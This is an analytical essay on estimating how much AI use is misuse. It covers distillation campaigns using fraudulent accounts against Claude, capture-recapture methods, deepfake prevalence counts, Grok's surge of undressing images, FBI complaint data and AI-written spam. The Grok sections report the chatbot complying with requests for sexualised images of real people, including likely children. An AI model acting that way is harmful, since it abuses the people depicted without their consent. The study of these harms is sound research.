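Distillation means training one AI model on another's outputs. Companies routinely do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it widely used and legitimate. The dispute is over distilling a rival's model without permission. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, notes that this often breaks the developer's terms of use and can copy a model's abilities without its safety measures. Fortune (2026) asks where such conduct ends and standard industry practice begins.

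In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Its September report describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gives counts for five. The daily averages below assume that activity continued throughout each period.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
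|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May–July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily rate is more than three times Moonshot's. The five totals add up to about 190 million, twelve times the February figure. Some of that increase may be due to better detection, since Anthropic strengthened its distillation classifiers during 2026.

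In September 2026 three US security agencies made similar accusations, saying that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, had distilled American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). This supports the American companies' account, but it is weaker independent confirmation if the agencies relied on those companies' data. Later that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attack on its models. Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) noted that OpenAI linked parts of the attack to people associated with Moonshot but gave no hard evidence.

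The effect of distillation on the misuse share depends on whether the share is measured in exchanges, accounts or organisations. Anthropic has not published a total for Claude to compare with these counts, so this example assumes 100 billion exchanges from May to July and 100 million accounts, with other misuse making up 0.1% of each. Alibaba's and Moonshot's 174 million exchanges would raise the misuse share of exchanges from 0.1% to 0.27%. The report mentions about 10,000 accounts in the two main networks it describes, which would raise the misuse share of accounts only from 0.1% to 0.11%. The number of organisations counted as misusing Claude would rise by two.

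Many of these exchanges would look legitimate to someone reading them. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly passed its customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and presented Claude's answers as its own model's. A customer asking for help with code had done nothing wrong and did not know that Claude was involved. The exchanges were misuse because of who sent the requests to Claude and what they did with the answers, so labelling even a perfect random sample of conversations one at a time would put most of this misuse in L.

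A policymaker worried about fraud has little reason to include distillation in a misuse count, because its immediate victim is the company whose model is copied, but someone worried about powerful models without safeguards has good reason to include it. A provider could serve both by reporting one figure with distillation and one without. A single total that included everything would depend mostly on a handful of companies' training schedules.

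### Estimating the total from two lists

Two AI providers could estimate the total number of offenders by applying capture–recapture to the ones they catch. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, letting them go and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose provider A has a list of 400 actors, meaning people or groups, and provider B has a list of 300. Sixty actors are on both. A has therefore caught 60 of the 300 actors on B's list, or 20%. If B's list is representative of all offenders, A has caught 20% of those too, and the total is 400 / 0.2 = 2,000. In general,

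N = n_A × n_B / m

where n_A and n_B are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of actors on both. The two lists contain 640 different actors, so about 1,360 have escaped both providers. Chance alone gives this estimate a 95% range of roughly 1,600 to 2,400.

That range assumes that being on one list doesn't make an actor more likely to be on the other. In practice some actors are conspicuous to everyone. Moonshot, for example, features in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's distillation reports. The following invented population would produce exactly the same lists:

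| | Actors | Caught by A | Caught by B | Caught by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 100 | 80 | 60 | 48 |
| Discreet | 6,400 | 320 | 240 | 12 |
| Total | 6,500 | 400 | 300 | 60 |

The formula still gives 2,000, less than a third of the true number. Most of the overlap comes from the 100 actors who were easy to catch, so the formula overestimates the share of the other actors that each provider catches. If the providers could tell the two groups apart, they could apply the formula to each and get the correct totals, 80 × 60 / 48 = 100 and 320 × 240 / 12 = 6,400. Real providers could at least separate, say, state espionage groups from small-time scammers, but differences within each group would still make the estimate too low.

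Tips between companies lower the estimate further. Suppose 20 of the 60 shared actors are on B's list only because A told B about them. Without the tips, B would have 280 actors and the overlap would be 40, so the estimate would be 2,800 instead of 2,000. Anthropic shares intelligence with industry partners where it considers this appropriate. Sharing is good for security, but a provider would have to record which actors it found unaided before anyone could use its list for this kind of estimate.

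Other errors make the estimate too high. An actor who uses only A's models can never appear on B's list, so the overlap can be small even if B is good at detection. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders may use different models at different stages of their work, so some overlap should exist, but nobody has published how many offenders do this. The overlap also shrinks when providers fail to recognise that they have listed the same actor. For example, Anthropic uses the label GTG-20006 for a Russian espionage group that appears to match the one others call Midnight Blizzard. If the providers recognised only 30 of their 60 shared actors, they would estimate a total of 4,000.

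Providers might not need to exchange customers' names to match offenders. They could use the same method to convert email addresses, phone numbers and payment details into scrambled codes, then count the matches. This should work for careless offenders. But the accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba used disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, so many skilled offenders would look like different people to each provider. Investigators would have to match those cases by the offenders' methods and infrastructure, which requires sharing far more information and making more judgement calls.

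The companies could probably run such a comparison for a narrow category, such as groups conducting covert influence campaigns, because they already publish detailed cases and there are few enough to match by hand. Even with a good estimate of the number of groups, they would still need a denominator to calculate a rate of misuse.

### Why companies publish cases and not rates

Anthropic says it publishes its cases because it believes it has a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse, and because it hopes they will help other developers recognise the same patterns and give governments a clearer view of new threats. It says it publishes its ban counts to enable "meaningful public dialogue about AI platform safety". Case studies serve the first set of aims well, since a security team can act on a description of an attack but not on a percentage, though a rate would be more useful for public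 dialogue.

Companies also have reasons to prefer publishing case studies to publishing misuse rates. A case study shows the company catching an offender, whereas a rate shows how much misuse takes place on its service. Rates can also make the company that looks hardest for misuse appear worse. Suppose 1% of one provider's users are misusers and it catches 80% of them, while 2% of a rival's users are misusers and it catches 20% of them. If both publish the share of users they caught, the first reports 0.8% and the second 0.4%, so the rival looks twice as safe even though its share of misusers is twice as high.

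Anthropic and OpenAI also have a commercial interest in the distillation cases, because the accused are their competitors and the accusations support restrictions on them. That is a reason to be careful about comparing distillation with other misuse by how much attention the reports give each. The interest doesn't make the counts wrong, and Anthropic supplies a lot of technical detail.

A provider could make its ban counts much more useful by also publishing the number of active accounts in the same period, the reasons for the bans and an estimate of the share of offending accounts it bans. To estimate that share, staff could run test accounts that imitate known kinds of misuse, without telling the enforcement team, and see what fraction get banned. If the team banned 40 of 100 test accounts, 20,000 correct bans for the same kind of misuse would suggest about 50,000 offending accounts. The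 test would not cover kinds of misuse that the staff hadn't thought of. A provider might reasonably keep the results for each kind private so that offenders could not choose the one it catches least often.

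## AI tools with no central usage log

Chatbot providers can count their own accounts and requests, but nobody has such a count for image and video generators that people download and run on their own computers. Researchers instead rely on posted images and videos, model download counts, and visits to websites that sell fake nudes. Most of this research concerns sexual deepfakes. One widely quoted estimate is that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic.

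### The 96% figure

The estimate comes from Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that developed deepfake-detection technology. Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019), in *The State of Deepfakes*, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online in June and July 2019 and classed 96% of them as non-consensual pornography. They looked in three places:

- Pornography sites devoted to deepfakes, which they found through forum links and Google searches for phrases such as "deepfake porn website". These held 13,254 videos.
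- The ten most popular general pornography sites, where they searched for the word "deepfake". These held 802.
- YouTube and three smaller video sites. On YouTube they counted only channels that mainly published deepfakes, because a keyword search also returned videos about deepfakes. The totals imply that this group held about 620 videos.

This search covered pornography much more thoroughly than other uses. It left out, for example, a comedy sketch on a YouTube channel that rarely posted deepfakes. Searching for the word "deepfake" also skewed the results toward pornography, because the Reddit user who coined it in 2017 ran a forum for putting celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. An advertiser using the same technique had little reason to call the result a deepfake.

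The true share of pornographic videos was 71% if the researchers missed 5,000 harmless videos, and 97% if they missed 5,000 pornographic ones. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how many harmless videos exist, which is what researchers know least about. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), a study of a UK survey, notes that there is little research on deepfakes made for education or entertainment.

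Even a complete search would have given a share of posted videos, not of all use of synthetic media. It would have left out photographs, audio, and face-swaps people made for fun and never uploaded.

The company Security Hero published a similar count in 2023, with 95,820 videos, 98% of them pornographic. FactCheckNI, which checked the figures after members of the Northern Ireland Assembly quoted them in January 2026, reported that the two companies used similar methods. Each result is therefore only weak confirmation of the other. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also repeats the 2019 result.

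Other counts suggest that Security Hero missed a lot of pornography. Wired's *Deepfake Porn Is Out of Control* (2023) reported at least 244,625 sexual deepfake videos on 35 sites, about two and a half times Security Hero's total for deepfakes of every kind. Using Wired's number would raise the pornographic share only from 98% to 99%. But the gap between the counts makes Security Hero's claim of a 550% rise since 2019 unreliable, because much of that rise could have come from a more thorough search.

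View counts come closer to measuring use, although they count how often deepfakes are watched, not how often they are made. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024) found that the site hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people in November 2023, with more than 1.5 billion views, or about 35,000 per video.

More recent work suggests that a smaller share of victims are now celebrities. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) collected 24,105 sexual deepfakes from a request board on the anonymous forum 4chan between 27 January and 8 March 2026. About 56% showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 5% in earlier research. Some of that difference comes from the choice of site, because MrDeepFakes allowed only celebrities as targets and 4chan has no such rule.

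### Grok's public feed

For a few weeks in early 2026, outsiders could measure misuse of a major AI tool directly. Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. When X users tag Grok in a public thread, it posts its answer there. In late December 2025, many began asking it to undress people in photographs others had posted. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) dates the surge to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. In the nine days from then, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine.

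The requests and images were both public, and the analytics company Tweet Binder could count the posts. Researchers could therefore classify a sample and apply the result to a known total, which normally only the provider can do.

Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, collected 20,000 images for the European non-profit AI Forensics and used a Google model to record whether each showed a person in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini. About 53% did, and a manual check of 100 images gave similar results. Conger and colleagues, writing for the New York Times, used one model to detect women and another to detect sexual content in 525,000 images, then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

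The highest estimate came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit. It classed 12,995 of 20,000 randomly chosen images (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying that share to the Center's total of 4.6 million images gives about 3 million. Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) reports that the classifier had an F1 score of 95%, a measure that combines precision and sensitivity. Errors of that size matter far less when the estimated share is 65% than when it is 0.1%.

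A separate count supports the general scale of the Times estimate, which averages 200,000 images a day. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) describes a 24-hour analysis in which the researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, or 161,000 a day.

The Guardian reported a higher percentage from a Dublin researcher's sample of about 500 posts, nearly three-quarters of which asked for non-consensual images. That is a share of posts, so it is not comparable with a share of images produced.

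The gap between 41% and 65% comes at least partly from definitions. The Times counted only women, while the Center included men and children and counted any image of a person in swimwear. Neither figure strictly measures the share of use that was misuse. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the Center did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented. Some of the images may have shown the person who asked for them. But consent was probably rare, since Bouchaud found that 97.5% of the replies tagging Grok were to somebody else's post.

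The Center's estimate for children is much less precise. The Center found 101 sexualised images of likely children in its sample and extrapolated to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports the estimate as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, treating a central estimate as a minimum and assuming that every image the Center counted meets that description.

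The percentages are also a poor measure of how much changed on 31 December. If half of Grok's images were already sexualised before that date, the share hardly moved while the number of images of victims rose about fourteenfold.

### After the restrictions

On 8 or 9 January, X limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying subscribers. About a week later it announced that the account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images with people in minimal attire fell below 10% by 13–14 January. This is the best evidence of a fall because AI Forensics used the same description before and after. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

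According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January.

For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. Of these, 51,477 included an image Grok had made, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041. A model flagged 2,643 of those conversations as cases where someone explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. One of the researchers reviewed every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations with retrievable images. Leaving out 57 in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture lowers the share to 2.94%.

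| Source | Period | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 Dec–1 Jan | Images with people in minimal attire | 53% |
| The Decoder, reporting the Center's count | 29 Dec–8 Jan | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 Jan | Sexualised images of women | at least 41% |
| AI Forensics | 13–14 Jan | Images with people in minimal attire | under 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 Feb–27 Mar | Image conversations where Grok met a request for a sexualised image of a real person | 3% |

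The drop from 65% to 3% overstates the improvement because the last row has a much narrower definition. Fontana and colleagues say they can't tell whether misuse rose or fell, since they have no comparable data from before the restrictions.

Their range of 2.94% to 3.05% reflects only the treatment of those 57 conversations. To test the model, they had people label 100 flagged conversations and 100 unflagged ones. The reported sensitivity of about 98% corresponds to roughly one miss in a sample that size. But each unflagged conversation they checked represents about 470 others, so a single real miss would raise the estimate from 3% to 4%. The estimate is also uncertain because the images in 1,436 conversations had disappeared, and users or moderators may have deleted the worst ones. If all 1,436 conversations were misuse, the share would be 5.8%.

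The researchers opened Grok's page of replies at random times and recorded the 20 or so latest conversations, so a conversation in a quiet hour was more likely to be recorded than one in a busy hour. This could bias the result in either direction if misuse is more common at some times of day.

The choice of unit affects the estimated rate of misuse more than any of these errors does. The confirmed cases were 3% of conversations with images but only 0.07% of all the Grok conversations collected, most of which were text. They involved 4.2% of the people who asked for images, and nine users accounted for a fifth of the cases.

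Public access to this evidence was never reliable. Fontana and colleagues first asked X for data under the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets researchers request public data from very large platforms. X refused, so they used ten accounts created for the purpose, which probably broke X's rules. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch.

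X's restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where use is private by default. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority involved nudity or sexual activity, but we can't treat that as a share of private use unless we know how it obtained the conversations. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that a Wired investigation had found dozens of sexual deepfakes still accessible on Grok's website. This shows that the problem persisted, but not how common it was.

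### Downloads and visits

A general image model can be adapted to depict a particular person by adding a small file known as a LoRA. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants made to depict identifiable people on two model-sharing sites, Hugging Face and Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Women were the targets of 96% of the variants, a figure unrelated to Deeptrace's 96%. Making a variant took as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

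The downloads average about 430 per variant, which is good evidence of demand, but they do not show how many images people made or how many of those were sexual. If one download in a hundred led to ten sexual images, the total would be 1.5 million. If one in ten led to 100, it would be 150 million. The same person may also download a file several times, and the count does not include people who get a copy from a friend.

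The 15 million downloads also don't give a misuse share. Calculating one would require the number of downloads of all models on the two sites, counted in the same way. Even then, the share would measure downloads rather than use, because a landscape model that a design studio uses every day and a celebrity model that someone tries once each count as one download.

Such counts can fall when a site deletes files, even if people still use copies of them. Civitai banned content depicting real people in May 2025, according to a 404 Media article cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). A search of Civitai after that date should find far fewer of these variants, but anyone who had already downloaded one could keep using it. Cui and colleagues found that users of the 4chan board shared thousands of adapted models and that such files are hard to remove from the internet permanently.

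"Nudification" apps and websites turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Almost any use on someone who has not agreed to it is misuse, so the share of misuse is probably very high. The amount of use is harder to measure. Fontana and colleagues cite audits of 20 such websites and 29 apps, but these describe what the services offer and how they make money, and do not count the images they produce.

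DeepNude, an early example, launched on 23 June 2019. Ajder and colleagues report that its website had 545,162 visits and 95,464 active users that month. Most of the visits probably came within a day of a critical article in Motherboard, so many visitors may have been curious readers. The heavy traffic also took the site offline, which would have stopped some people from getting the app. Visits are therefore even weaker evidence of use than downloads. The figures also come from an advertisement offering the business for sale, and the owners had an incentive to make it look popular.

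A European Union ban on AI nudification tools has applied since 2 December 2026. Vergnolle, writing that week, asks whether Europe needs more rules or better enforcement of existing ones. Like sanctions on cryptocurrency services, the ban will make the count of illegal tools jump even if nobody builds a new one. Researchers can avoid this jump by keeping a definition that does not depend on the law, such as sexualised images of real people made without their consent, and reporting the legal count separately.

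The ban may also distort the data. If a website blocks European visitors and they return through a service that hides their location, recorded European visits will fall by more than actual use does.

### Displacement to downloadable models

When one tool becomes more restricted, some misusers may move to another, just as some drug buyers moved from bitcoin to Monero. An invented example shows how this affects a provider's figures. A hosted image generator handles a million requests a month, of which 20,000 are misuse. People also make 100,000 requests a month to models they have downloaded to their own computers, of which 10,000 are misuse. The provider then installs a filter, and 15,000 monthly misuse requests move from its service to the downloaded models.

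| | Misuse before | Share before | Misuse after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted generator | 20,000 | 2.0% | 5,000 | 0.5% |
| Downloaded models | 10,000 | 10.0% | 25,000 | 21.7% |
| All use | 30,000 | 2.7% | 30,000 | 2.7% |

The provider can truthfully report a 75% fall in misuse on its service, although total misuse is unchanged. If only 60% of the requests that left the service moved elsewhere and the rest stopped, total misuse would fall by 20%, from 30,000 to 24,000. Total misuse could also rise, because people who no longer pay per image or have requests refused may make more images.

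There is good evidence that many people who make sexual deepfakes choose downloadable models. Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector to infer which model had produced each image or video they collected from 4chan. It attributed 42.7% of the images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, both of which anyone can download and run without the safeguards of a hosted service. These percentages are approximate, since a detector can identify only the models it was trained to recognise. They also cover only one forum, which people use partly because it has few rules.

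The Grok episode is evidence in the other direction. Stable Diffusion was available throughout 2025, but the surge came when a popular social network offered a tool that needed no installation and posted the results in front of an audience. People drawn by the convenience and the audience may not have bothered to set up a model at home after X restricted Grok. Running a model at home also takes suitable equipment. Cui and colleagues put the graphics memory needed at 8 gigabytes for one Stable Diffusion model and at 24 for one version of Wan, more than many home computers have.

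But people on the 4chan board can post a photograph and ask someone else to make the image, and the most active maker produced 780 of the items in the study. One person with suitable hardware can therefore serve hundreds of people who have lost access to a hosted tool.

*Grok'd*, a report from the Centre for Information Resilience, argues that basic safeguards can work, noting that tools such as ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana have been "far less visibly abused at scale". This is some evidence for safeguards, but ChatGPT's images don't appear automatically in a public feed, so the same amount of abuse would be less visible than with Grok.

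The most direct test of displacement concerns websites, not models. In 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. A week later, the website MrDeepFakes closed. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied what happened on three other forums. For each forum, they combined sections on other kinds of pornography into a weighted average that had closely followed the deepfake section before the bill passed. They used that average to estimate how the deepfake section would have developed without the bill and the closure.

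After these events, the deepfake section of one unnamed site received 737 more posts a week than expected, a second site's AI section received 103 more, and the 4chan request board received 3,294 more. In a sample of 1,000 threads from that board, 86% began with a request for a sexual deepfake.

Activity clearly did not collapse, and displacement from MrDeepFakes can explain only part of the increase. MrDeepFakes had 48,734 posts in the data that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite, an average of about 160 a week since it opened in 2018. Even if all of its activity had moved to the first site, it would account for less than a quarter of the extra posts there. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also find growth beyond displacement. The rise at that site began in March, before the House vote, and they suggest that users may have anticipated the law or reacted to British rules. Better AI tools are another possible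 cause. They would increase posts in the deepfake section but not in the comparison sections, so with this method, their effect would look like an effect of the law.

The evidence suggests that when a hosted tool is restricted, committed offenders move to other tools and many casual ones probably stop. The restriction should therefore reduce total misuse, but by less than the provider's own figures show. Nobody has tracked enough individual users across tools to estimate how much less.

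### What partial records could add

The share for all use is an average of the part that someone can observe and the part that nobody can. Let w be the observed fraction of all use, s₁ the misuse share within it, and s₂ the misuse share in the rest. Then

s = w × s₁ + (1 − w) × s₂

If providers observe 80% of use and find that 0.5% of it is misuse, and between 2% and 20% of the remaining use is misuse, then the overall misuse share is between 0.8% and 4.4%. If they observe 95% of use, the range narrows to between 0.6% and 1.5%. Finding out how much people use downloaded models would therefore narrow the estimate a great deal, even if the misuse share among those users remained as uncertain.

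Model-sharing sites could supply some of the missing usage data by publishing total downloads by type of model, the number of different accounts that made them, and how many files the sites removed and why. A site that also lets visitors run models on its own servers could compare downloads with the number of images made there. Companies that rent out computing power could report roughly how much of it goes to image generation, though they often couldn't tell without inspecting what customers run.

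Researchers could estimate lawful use, which is missing from nearly every study of deepfakes, by recruiting a panel of volunteers who use image models at home and agree to install software that counts their images without storing them. The panel would be a poor way to estimate misuse, because offenders would be reluctant to join. If 5% of home users are misusers, and 10% of lawful users but only 1% of misusers agree to take part, misusers will make up about 0.5% of the panel.

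Organisations that remove illegal images record many offences but no lawful use. The British child-protection charity IWF (2026) reports that AI-generated material is still a comparatively small proportion of the child abuse imagery it deals with, though its volume and severity are growing fast. This proportion is AI's share of one type of crime. To calculate a misuse share, a researcher would need the number of AI-made abuse images in existence, of which the charity sees only some, and an estimate of all the images people make with AI, which a panel could help to provide.

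## Victim reports and surveys

Victims can report a crime whatever tool the offender used, so complaints and surveys can include cases that AI providers' records miss. But they don't measure lawful use, so on their own, researchers can use them to estimate only the technology's share of crime and the size of the losses, not the share of the technology's use that is misuse.

### Complaints to the FBI

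The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, or IC3, collects reports of online crime, mostly from Americans. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives these totals:

| | Complaints | Share of complaints | Reported losses | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 100% | $20.9 billion | 100% |
| Cryptocurrency | 181,565 | 18% | $11.4 billion | 54% |
| AI | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893 million | 4.3% |

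Cryptocurrency is involved in more than half of reported losses, although Chainalysis puts the illicit share of crypto volume below 1%. Losses involving cryptocurrency rose by 22% in 2025, but total reported losses rose by 26%, so cryptocurrency's share fell from about 56% to 54%.

The FBI's definitions are loose. It counts a complaint as AI-related if it mentions AI, and as cryptocurrency-related if it mentions virtual currency. A complaint about a blackmailer who demanded bitcoin counts as cryptocurrency-related even if the victim never paid. A complaint from someone who put money into a fake "AI trading bot" can count as AI-related even if the scammers used no AI. This may matter a lot, because investment fraud makes up 71% of the losses in AI-related complaints. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) is one of several news stories that describe complaints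 mentioning AI as scams that AI made possible.

The figures are also inexact. The FBI's tables on AI list 7,623 complaints that also involve cryptocurrency, with losses of $659 million. Its tables on cryptocurrency list 8,712 complaints that also involve AI, with losses of $742 million. These should be the same complaints. On either count, about three-quarters or more of the AI losses are also cryptocurrency losses, so adding the two rows of the table together would count those losses twice.

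### How many victims report

Surveys can reach victims who never complained to anyone. In a 2017 national survey, the US Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated that 1.25% of adults had been victims of personal financial fraud in the previous 12 months. Only 14% of those victims had told the police.

Dividing reported losses by the share of victims who report gives an estimate of total losses that depends almost entirely on that share. TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) compares an estimated $150 billion in losses with the $20.9 billion reported to the FBI, which implies that victims report 14% of losses. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) gives $15.9 billion in reported scam losses and estimates the total at more than $500 billion a year, which would put reporting at about 3%. People who lose large sums are probably more likely to report them than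 people who lose $50, so the share of victims who report may be a poor guide to the share of losses reported.

Dollar losses are also hard to estimate from surveys, because a few very large losses make up much of the total. The FBI heard from 18,589 people who had each lost more than $100,000 in cases involving cryptocurrency. That is roughly one American adult in 14,000, so a survey of 50,000 adults would include three or four of them. One more or fewer would noticeably change the estimated losses.

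Ransomware figures give a rough idea of how much of one crime the FBI records. The FBI recorded $60 million in ransomware losses for 2023, less than 5% of the $1.25 billion in ransom payments that Chainalysis now counts worldwide for that year. Many of the victims were outside the United States. The FBI also notes that some organisations report an attack without giving a loss, and that its total omits attacks reported directly to its field offices.

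Under-reporting distorts estimates of a technology's share of crime only when victims report at different rates depending on whether the technology was used. If one victim in ten complains, whether or not the scammer used AI, AI's share of complaints matches its share of frauds, even though the total is far too low. Suppose instead that scammers use AI in 20% of frauds, and 5% of those victims complain, compared with 10% of other victims. AI's share of complaints would be 11%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that embarrassment and fear of further harm discourage people from reporting AI-enabled fraud or abuse, though embarrassment also affects victims of ordinary romance scams.

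### Whether victims can tell

Victims often cannot tell that a scammer used AI. The same report cites a study in which people mistook AI-written text for human writing 77% of the time, and another in which listeners mistook AI-generated voices for real speakers 80% of the time.

Researchers can examine scam messages directly instead of relying on victims. Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, ran three AI-text detectors on hundreds of thousands of unwanted and malicious emails that the security company Barracuda had caught between February 2022 and April 2025. They assumed that people wrote all the emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they counted any of those that a detector flagged as false positives and calculated its error rate on real emails. They also tested the detectors on emails they had generated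 with AI.

Using their most precise detector, researchers estimated that by April 2025 AI had written at least 51% of spam and at least 14% of business email compromise, in which a scammer poses as someone like a boss or supplier to obtain a payment. The spam estimate would change little even if the detector were fairly inaccurate. If it caught every AI-written email but also flagged 5% of human-written ones, and the researchers had not corrected for this, the true share would still be 48% for spam but only 9.5% for business email compromise.

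The error rate from 2022 may not hold for 2025, since people's writing and scammers' templates change. The sample also comes from one company, and Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) notes that most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken. Despite its title, the study covers spam that Barracuda had detected, so if AI helps spam get past filters, the AI-generated share of spam in inboxes could be higher. The share has probably grown since April 2025, as it had been rising steadily.

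The email study suggests that victims miss most uses of AI. Only 135 of the FBI's 24,768 complaints about business email compromise, or 0.5%, mention AI, while at least 14% of the emails in the study involved it. If the two sets of frauds were alike, victims would have mentioned AI in about one in 26 of the cases that involved it. The complaints differ somewhat because they cover the whole of 2025 and include attacks that got past any filter, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

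Investment fraud complaints that mention AI account for $632 million of more than $8 billion in losses. The FBI similarly takes this to show that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. This is plausible, but the figures would look the same if most of the scammers had not used AI.

Victims can also suspect AI where there was none, and publicity makes this more likely. Suppose scammers use AI against 200 of 1,000 victims. At first, half of the 200 recognise it, and 2% of the other 800 wrongly suspect it, so 116 victims (11.6%) report AI. After a year of news stories about voice cloning, 70% of the 200 recognise it, but 15% of the other 800 now suspect it. The number of victims reporting AI rises to 260 (26%), although scammers' use of AI has not changed.

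*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) shows how these uncertainties multiply. It estimates that deepfake-enabled "pig butchering", in which scammers gain someone's trust and steer them into a fake cryptocurrency investment, had about 1.24 million victims in 2025. The estimate starts from about 62,000 complaints to the FBI, which implies 20 victims per complaint. It also treats all of these complaints as deepfake cases, although the paper notes that nobody can tell exactly how many were. Applying the same multiplier to the 4,356 investment complaints that mention AI gives about 87,000 victims, one-fourteenth as many.

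### New boxes on the form

The FBI first recorded AI as a separate label in its 2025 data, which include 22,364 complaints with that label. Its tables mark AI as "not captured" for 2023 and 2024, so charting those years as zero would wrongly suggest that scammers began using AI in 2025. The count may also rise in the second year because complainants and the FBI's analysts are getting used to the label.

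Complaint counts can jump when recording changes, even in an established category. Phishing complaints from people over 60 rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, while total phishing complaints fell by 36%. A 17-fold rise within a shrinking total looks more like a change in how the FBI recorded age or type of crime than a shift by scammers toward older people.

Reports of child sexual abuse material linked to generative AI have grown even faster. The US clearing house NCMEC received 4,700 in 2023 and more than 400,000 in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). Many do not establish what part AI played, and several can concern the same victim or image, so the increase is poor evidence that abuse grew 85-fold, though abuse may well have grown a great deal.

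### From one share to the other

Bayes' rule connects the technology's share of crime to its misuse share. For an item drawn at random from a pool that contains both crimes and lawful activity,

P(crime | AI) = P(AI | crime) × P(crime) / P(AI)

The left side is the misuse share, s, and P(AI | crime) is AI's share of crime, t. In the earlier notation, where M + N is all crime of the type and M + L is all use, this becomes

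s = t × (M + N) / (M + L)

Every quantity has to be in the same unit.

Suppose scammers run 200,000 scams in a month and use a chatbot in half of them, with an average of 20 conversations per AI-assisted scam. Those 100,000 scams account for two million of the four billion chatbot conversations people hold that month. Scams therefore make up 0.05% of AI use, even though half of all scams involve AI. If scammers began using AI in every scam, that share would only double, to 0.1%. Dividing the number of AI-assisted scams, instead of the number of scam conversations, by four billion would give 0.0025%, which is too low by a factor of 20.

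Email gives a very different result, and no conversion is needed because both figures count emails. Suppose AI writes 51% of spam, as estimated, and spam is about 47% of all email, Kaspersky's figure for 2024. If AI also writes 10% of lawful email, then 82% of AI-written emails are spam. If AI writes lawful email as often as it writes spam, the share is 47%. The two companies' samples differ, and the 10% is invented, but spam is probably a large part of AI-written email even if it is a tiny part of what people ask chatbots to do, since a spammer can ask for one message and send it to a million addresses.

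### Checking other estimates

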